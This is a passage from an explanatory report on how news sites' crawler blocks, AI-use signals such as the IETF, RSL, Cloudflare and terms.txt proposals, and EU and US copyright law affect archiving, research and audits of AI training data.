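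The index covers prominent companies but not universities or nonprofits, so it leaves out developers such as the Allen Institute and the Apertus team, which publish far more. Their openness lets researchers test the tracing tools, but it doesn't reveal what OpenAI or Google trained on.

### Which checks a block on news sites harms

Suppose a newspaper refuses both Common Crawl and the Internet Archive at its server. The effect depends on which record a check needs:

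| Check | Record needed | Effect of the newspaper's block |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the sites in an open corpus | The corpus | None |
| Tracing an open model's answer | Its training text | None |
| Matching a closed model's recitation to an article | A copy of the article | The newspaper can still do it; outsiders may not be able to |
| Comparing versions of a developer's policy | Old copies of the developer's site | None |
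| Testing a knowledge cutoff | Facts with known dates | Small |
| Studying the newspaper's past opt-outs | Its old robots.txt and terms | Severe |

The first two checks still work because researchers search the text that the model trained on. If a new corpus doesn't contain the newspaper's articles, the newspaper's absence from the list is correct. Outsiders can't use these two checks on closed models.

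Crawler blocking by a news site does little harm to cutoff tests, because they need only facts that other sites also report. On average, ten outlets had covered each story that Pęzik and colleagues selected, and only 268 of the team's 1,713 questions came from the Guardian and the Times. Li and colleagues used no news sites. A test of what models know about one town would be harder to build if the town's only newspaper had closed its archive.

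Blocking crawlers does more harm when a newspaper's own article is the evidence. If an AI executive tells a reporter that the company never trains on paywalled articles, the interview may be the only public record of that statement. If the newspaper later corrected or deleted the article, outsiders would have no independent copy to compare with the company's later claims.

An AI company, like a newspaper, can block the Internet Archive's crawler or ask the Archive to remove its pages. Doing so would hinder checks on the company's statements far more than anything a publisher does.

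## Whether laws and technical signals can separate archiving and research from AI training

A newspaper can't use robots.txt to say that libraries may keep its articles but AI companies may not train on them, because the file's rules apply to crawlers, not to uses. Site owners, archivists and AI developers all accept that this is a fault. Cloudflare gave it as the reason for creating its own signal, and three other groups have proposed alternatives. EU copyright law also treats research differently from commercial copying. All of these approaches run into difficulty when copies pass from one holder to another.

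### Rules that name a use

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which published the formal robots.txt standard, is working on a common signal. Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, propose a new kind of line for robots.txt:

```
User-agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

Every crawler, including the Internet Archive's and Common Crawl's, may still fetch the whole site, but the last line is a request not to train AI on the pages collected. A server can also send this request in the HTTP header of each page. This suits archives better because Common Crawl stores the headers with the pages, so a developer who downloads an old crawl could find the request alongside the article.

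*A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines three uses. "AI training" means changing the parameters of a generative model. "AI use" means feeding such a model a page that the user didn't supply. "Search" means picking out pages and sending people to them. A site that allows search also allows training models used only to run the search engine, even if it refuses AI training in general.

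The vocabulary has no category for archiving or research. Some research is unaffected, because an auditor who searches a crawl for benchmark questions doesn't change any model's parameters, so `train-ai=n` doesn't apply. But it does apply to a university team that trains a small generative model to measure the compliance gap, and the vocabulary provides no way to distinguish that team from a company.

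The terms.txt proposal can. Chowdhury gives it five purposes, including archiving and research. In that format, the newspaper could write:

```
Path: /articles/
Unsigned: challenge
Purpose: search     allow  use=reference
Purpose: archive    allow  use=full
Purpose: research   allow  use=full
Purpose: train-ai   deny
```

A crawler signs each request with a cryptographic key that identifies its operator. The signed part of the request also states the crawler's purpose. The server checks the signature, looks up the purpose, and either sends the page with a signed receipt or refuses. In Chowdhury's tests, this process added at most 0.65 milliseconds to a request.

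A signature proves who stated the purpose, but not that the statement is true. Chowdhury acknowledges this and leaves what happens after delivery to audits and contracts. If a company claims to be archiving and then trains on the articles, the newspaper at least has a signed record of the claim.

A more immediate problem is that the file's second line, `Unsigned: challenge`, would turn away the newspaper's readers too, because it refuses any request without a signature and ordinary browsers don't sign theirs. Chowdhury's example applies this setting only to premium pages and lets unsigned requests for ordinary articles through. A crawler can therefore get those articles by leaving off its signature, whatever the file's rules on training.

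Really Simple Licensing (RSL) takes another approach and sorts users as well as uses. The RSL Technical Steering Committee's *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (2025) lets a site write a licence like this one:

```
<license>
  <permits type="usage">all</permits>
  <permits type="user">non-commercial education</permits>
</license>
```

Under Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a publisher can write a licence that lets schools, universities and noncommercial users process its pages in any way, including AI training, but does not let commercial users do so. A second licence could let everyone build search indexes. RSL has no term for archiving, so an archive has to rely on the term "all", which covers every use.

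The user classes depend on who runs the program, not who benefits from the result. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, could reasonably claim to be a noncommercial user even though companies train on what it collects. Those companies would still need a licence for their own use, but they would already have the articles.

### Who has adopted the signals, and what backs them

| Signal | Uses it can name | Can it favour research? | Adoption | Enforcement |
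|---|---|---|---|---|
| IETF preferences | AI training, AI use, search | No | Drafts only | None |
| RSL | Several AI uses, search | Yes, by type of user | Over 1,500 organisations endorse it | Optional licence checks and encryption |
| Cloudflare's Content Signals | AI training, AI input, search, and how much a bot may reuse | No | Some Cloudflare customers; many Czech and Slovak shops | Cloudflare can withdraw a bot's "Verified" status |
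| terms.txt | AI training, agents, search, archiving, research | Yes, by purpose | A prototype | The site's server checks signed requests |

The IETF's signal has the best chance of becoming universal, but agreement has been slow. In November 2025, after a failed attempt to approve its drafts, the group drafting it was "back to square one", according to a meeting summary (IETF, 2025). In March 2026 one of the group's chairs reported that it had removed many of the contentious terms from the vocabulary (IETF, 2026). The group was due to submit its specifications in August 2026, but it published another draft in September, with a warning that the text doesn't reflect consensus. Lumar, a company that sells website analysis, found no deployments of the signal beyond its authors' own demonstrations.

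The charter of the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* working group excludes technical enforcement, crawler authentication, and auditing of AI training, so the group can't add enforcement later without a new mandate.

RSL's figure of 1,500, from the RSL Technical Steering Committee's *RSL AI Licensing 1.0 Now an Official Industry Standard* (2025), is the number of endorsements, not the number of websites that have published a licence. The announcement names the Associated Press, the Guardian and USA Today among the supporters, but none of the large AI developers whose cooperation the system needs.

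Cloudflare's Content Signals are already on many sites, but site owners seldom chose them. In Lawenda's survey, only 0.32 to 2.09 percent of sites behind Cloudflare, depending on the country, used its managed robots.txt, which owners have to switch on. But Content Signals made up 81 percent of Czech opt-outs and 75 percent of Slovak ones, mostly because the shop host Shoptet includes them by default.

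The newest version of Cloudflare's signal may be bad for archives. In July 2026, Lee and Becker added a field for how much of a page a bot may reuse. The level "reference" lets a bot index, quote and link back, while "full" lets it summarise and reproduce. Cloudflare now writes "reference" into its managed files, but a web archive needs "full" because it shows readers the whole page. Bots that reproduce pages in full also can't have Verified status, and Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default. Its list of eleven kinds of bot behaviour includes podcast feeds and advertising checks, but not archiving. Read literally, the rules treat the Wayback Machine much like a site that republishes stolen articles, though Cloudflare may well make exceptions for libraries.

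Publishers may have little reason to replace a block with a signal. Suppose ten developers train on Common Crawl, and seven of them would honour a no-training signal. If a newspaper blocks Common Crawl's crawler, none of the ten can get its new articles through Common Crawl. If it admits the crawler and adds the signal, the other three can train on those articles. Researchers and historians would gain a great deal from the change, but the newspaper would gain almost nothing and take on the risk of unwanted training.

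The signals also differ in how they handle changed preferences. Under the IETF draft, a new preference applies only once a crawler has read the new robots.txt and fetched the page again, so older copies keep the old preference. RSL requires anyone relying on a licence to recheck it every 30 days, unless the licence sets another period. The Apertus team went further than either by applying later opt-outs to old crawls.

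### Two exceptions in EU copyright law

EU law gives some of these signals legal force. A 2019 directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining, which means analysing large amounts of text or other data by computer. Both apply only to material that the person copying it can lawfully access.

Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries, that mine text and data for scientific research. Owners can't opt out of this exception. Lawenda notes that the directive also protects it from being overridden by contracts, so owners can't forbid the mining in their terms of service. Researchers may keep their copies to verify results, as an auditor of training data needs to do.

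Article 4 covers everyone else, including companies that develop AI, but copyright owners can opt out. A newspaper can therefore forbid a company to mine an article that a university may mine freely. The EU's AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and obey these opt-outs.

This is close to the separation researchers want, but it helps archives less. Another article lets heritage institutions make preservation copies of works permanently in their collections, which doesn't help with a news page they never collected. None of these exceptions lets a library show old news pages to the public, as the Wayback Machine does. Libraries have to rely on other rules for that, such as legal deposit.

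A German case shows how hard it is to separate research from commercial training. LAION, a nonprofit association, publishes a dataset of images paired with descriptions, and companies have used it to train image generators. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for copying one of his photographs while building the dataset. In December 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg dismissed the claim. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* explains that LAION could rely on the research exception because it is a noncommercial association doing AI research. CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig* reports that the court also relied on the general exception.

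If the ruling stands, a nonprofit can assemble a dataset under an exception that owners can't refuse, then publish it for companies to use. The companies still need a legal basis for their own copies. LAION's dataset contains image addresses, not the images themselves, so a company has to fetch each picture from a site that may block it. Common Crawl supplies the pages themselves, so the owner has no further chance to refuse.

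Kneschke appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which scheduled a hearing for 3 September 2026, according to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026). The court hadn't ruled by October.

It is also unsettled whether the exceptions cover generative AI training at all (Verfassungsblog, 2025). A Munich court held in November 2025 that the general exception covers copying to assemble a training corpus, but not the copying that occurs when a model memorises works. In *Like Company v Google Ireland*, a Hungarian court has asked the EU's Court of Justice whether training involves reproduction and whether Article 4 applies to it. The Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, gave a non-binding opinion on 3 November 2026, finding that a chatbot may infringe publishers' rights when it reuses news pages in real time (Digital Policy Alert).

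If the court decides that Article 4 doesn't cover training, developers will generally need permission whether or not a site has opted out. A no-training signal would then matter much less in Europe.

### What counts as an opt-out

Under the directive, owners must reserve their rights "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for material online. In Germany, an opt-out is effective only if it is machine-readable, and Polish law also requires metadata. Slovak law doesn't require any particular form. A sentence in a site's terms of service might therefore be a valid opt-out in Slovakia but not in Germany, though Slovak courts have to interpret their law in line with the directive.

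Kneschke's case turned partly on whether an opt-out was machine-readable. The agency that displayed his photograph had used ordinary language on its website to forbid automated copying. The first court suggested in passing that a computer could now read such a sentence. According to *Laion AI image scraping row escalates* (Preiss, 2025), the appeal court rejected the opt-out because it was not machine-readable. It described the legal question as disputed and the requirement as not tied to a particular technology.

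Whether to count opt-outs in terms of service matters a lot to some publishers but affects few websites. Lawenda estimates that these opt-outs appear on less than 0.1 percent of sites in each of the five countries studied. Counting those that appear only there would raise the number of German opt-outs by about 5 percent.

Robots.txt has had mixed results in court. The Budapest Court of Appeal accepted it as a machine-readable objection in a case about a search engine. The District Court of Amsterdam found a robots.txt file insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers. Robots.txt may therefore be an acceptable format for an objection, but a particular file may exclude too few crawlers. For example, a newspaper that lists only GPTBot and CCBot has not clearly opted out of crawling by bots it doesn't know about.

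A newspaper couldHNow use a line such as `Content-Usage: train-ai=n`, addressed to all crawlers, to refuse AI training without blocking archives. But the IETF draft applies preferences only to pages that crawlers may fetch. If the newspaper disallows a page and also adds the line, the page has no stated preference under the draft, even if someone later finds a copy elsewhere.

It is also unsettled whether a vendor's default setting counts as a valid opt-out. The law assumes that the owner decides, but vendors' defaults produced between 15 and 78 percent of the opt-outs on Lawenda's lists. If courts ruled that a default doesn't express the owner's choice, most of the Czech opt-outs could lose their legal force.

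The European Commission could settle some of this by listing the signals that developers must recognise. It consulted on such a list from December 2025 to January 2026, but had not published one by October. Meanwhile, developers can sign a voluntary code of practice that commits them to obey robots.txt. Signing doesn't prove that they comply with copyright law, and the code doesn't affect other valid forms of opt-out.

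### Fair use and robots.txt in US courts

US copyright law has no opt-out system. Courts decide whether a particular use was fair by weighing several factors, including its purpose and its effect on the market for the original.

In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for AI developers, for different reasons. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to settle the case for $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had not shown that its models harmed the market for their books. He thought authors with better evidence might often win.

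A federal judge in Delaware had ruled the other way that February in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, holding that a start-up's copying was not fair use. The start-up had used summaries of court decisions from Westlaw, a legal research service, to train a competing search tool that didn't generate text.

All three rulings depend on what the developer did with the copies and how it got them. That should favour researchers and archives, but it doesn't guarantee that they would win. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against the Internet Archive for lending scanned books, because the scans served the same purpose as the originals. A dated copy of a news page that has since changed serves a different purpose from the current page, but a copy of today's paywalled article might not, which is an argument for delaying its release.

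US courts have given robots.txt little force of its own. Ziff Davis, which publishes PCMag and Mashable, claimed that OpenAI had ignored its robots.txt and so broken a law against getting around technical locks on copyrighted works. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the claim in December 2025. He compared the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass, which shows what the owner wants but doesn't control access to the lawn.

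The ruling didn't decide whether the training itself was lawful, but it gives publishers a reason to prefer active blocking, which is more likely to count as a technical lock. A policy of enforcing only real barriers therefore encourages publishers to put them up, and these barriers keep out libraries as well as AI companies.

### What developers have to disclose

The AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's template, published in July 2025, covers the names of the developer's crawlers, the period in which they collected data, and the most important domains they crawled. Large developers must list the top 10 percent of domains by the amount of content taken, and smaller firms must list the top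 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

California's law on training data, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to provide a high-level summary of their datasets, but not a list of domains. The summary must include the sources or owners of the data, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and when the developer collected it.

| What an auditor wants to know | EU summary | California's law |
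|---|---|---|
| Did the developer crawl this newspaper? | Yes, if the site is in the listed share of domains | Only if the developer names it as a source |
| Did it train on a given article? | No | No |
| Did it license newspaper archives? | Whether it has commercial licences, but not with whom | Whether it bought or licensed data |
| When did it collect the text? | The period of crawling | The period for each dataset |

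If a developer crawled 30 million domains, the EU list would include 3 million of them. A large newspaper would certainly be listed, and a small one with a few thousand articles might be too, since many sites have only a handful of pages. If a site is missing, the developer may have skipped it or taken too little to list. The list doesn't show how many pages came from each domain, so an auditor can't use it to measure the balance between careful newspapers and misinformation sites.

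The list of domains covers only sites that the developer crawled or had someone crawl for it. Public datasets go in a separate part of the summary, where a developer can name Common Crawl without listing the sites inside it. If a model was trained on an article from Common Crawl, the article's domain can therefore be missing from the list.

The EU summary could still help show whether AI developers use the Wayback Machine to get news that publishers have blocked them from crawling. If a developer took a large amount of text directly from the Wayback Machine, archive.org ought to appear among its top domains. That listing wouldn't prove that the developer took news, because the Archive also hosts books and other material. But it would justify asking which pages the developer had copied, and publishers now have no comparable evidence. If archive.org were absent from every large developer's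 list, the concern would look considerably weaker, at least for direct scraping.

Neither law lets outsiders check developers' answers against the training data. The Commission can demand documents from a developer, but a university can't. Outsiders can only compare a summary of a closed model's data with other public statements. Fully open models allow a much better test. Hernández-Cano and colleagues released the scripts that prepared Apertus's training data, so an outsider can repeat the filtering and look for pages that should have been removed.

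### When the page itself is blocked

Article 3 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive permits a university to copy articles for text and data mining, but it doesn't require a newspaper to let the university's crawler in. EU law does tell member states to make copyright owners provide access when technical protection stops people from using certain exceptions, including Article 3. It is unclear whether ordinary bot blocking counts as technical protection, and owners may take measures to protect the security of their networks. Asking one publisher for access is feasible, but a study of 10,000 sites would need thousands of separate requests.

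Many researchers also voluntarily stay off sites whose owners ask crawlers to keep out. Lawenda's crawler, for example, obeyed robots.txt and waited up to ten seconds between requests when site owners asked for a delay. A signal that allowed research would help such projects immediately, because their operators already follow site owners' requests.

For pages behind a block, the most promising arrangement lets researchers test the text without taking it away. The HathiTrust Research Center does this for millions of digitised library books. Researchers run their programs on its secure computers and take out only results that can't substitute for the books.

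A news archive could offer something similar for contamination tests. The publisher would send its articles to a library, which would index them and tell researchers only whether a given 50-character string appears. Checking 1,000 benchmark questions, with 20 strings for each, would take 20,000 queries.

Someone could abuse the service by guessing an article one character at a time. With a language model's help, each character might take about three guesses, so 20,000 queries would reveal fewer than 7,000 characters, or roughly two articles. A limit on queries would therefore stop bulk copying while still allowing an audit. The library would have to keep the index itself private, since anyone who has it can rebuild the text.

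This would restore part of what auditors lose when a site blocks Common Crawl. It wouldn't show what a developer trained on, and it would probably favour researchers at established institutions. A yes-or-no answer wouldn't be enough for a freelance reporter who needs the page itself to see how a headline changed.

Delayed release serves readers better, provided the archive receives the article on the day it appears. The right delay depends on the use. A historian can often wait twenty years for an article, but a reporter checking whether a newspaper quietly altered a story needs it within days, and a contamination test may be useless by the time the next model comes out. A library could therefore answer researchers' queries at once and open the pages to the public later.

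An embargo only delays AI training. Once the pages are public, a developer can collect them as easily as a historian can, unless a law forbids it or the developer respects a signal against it.
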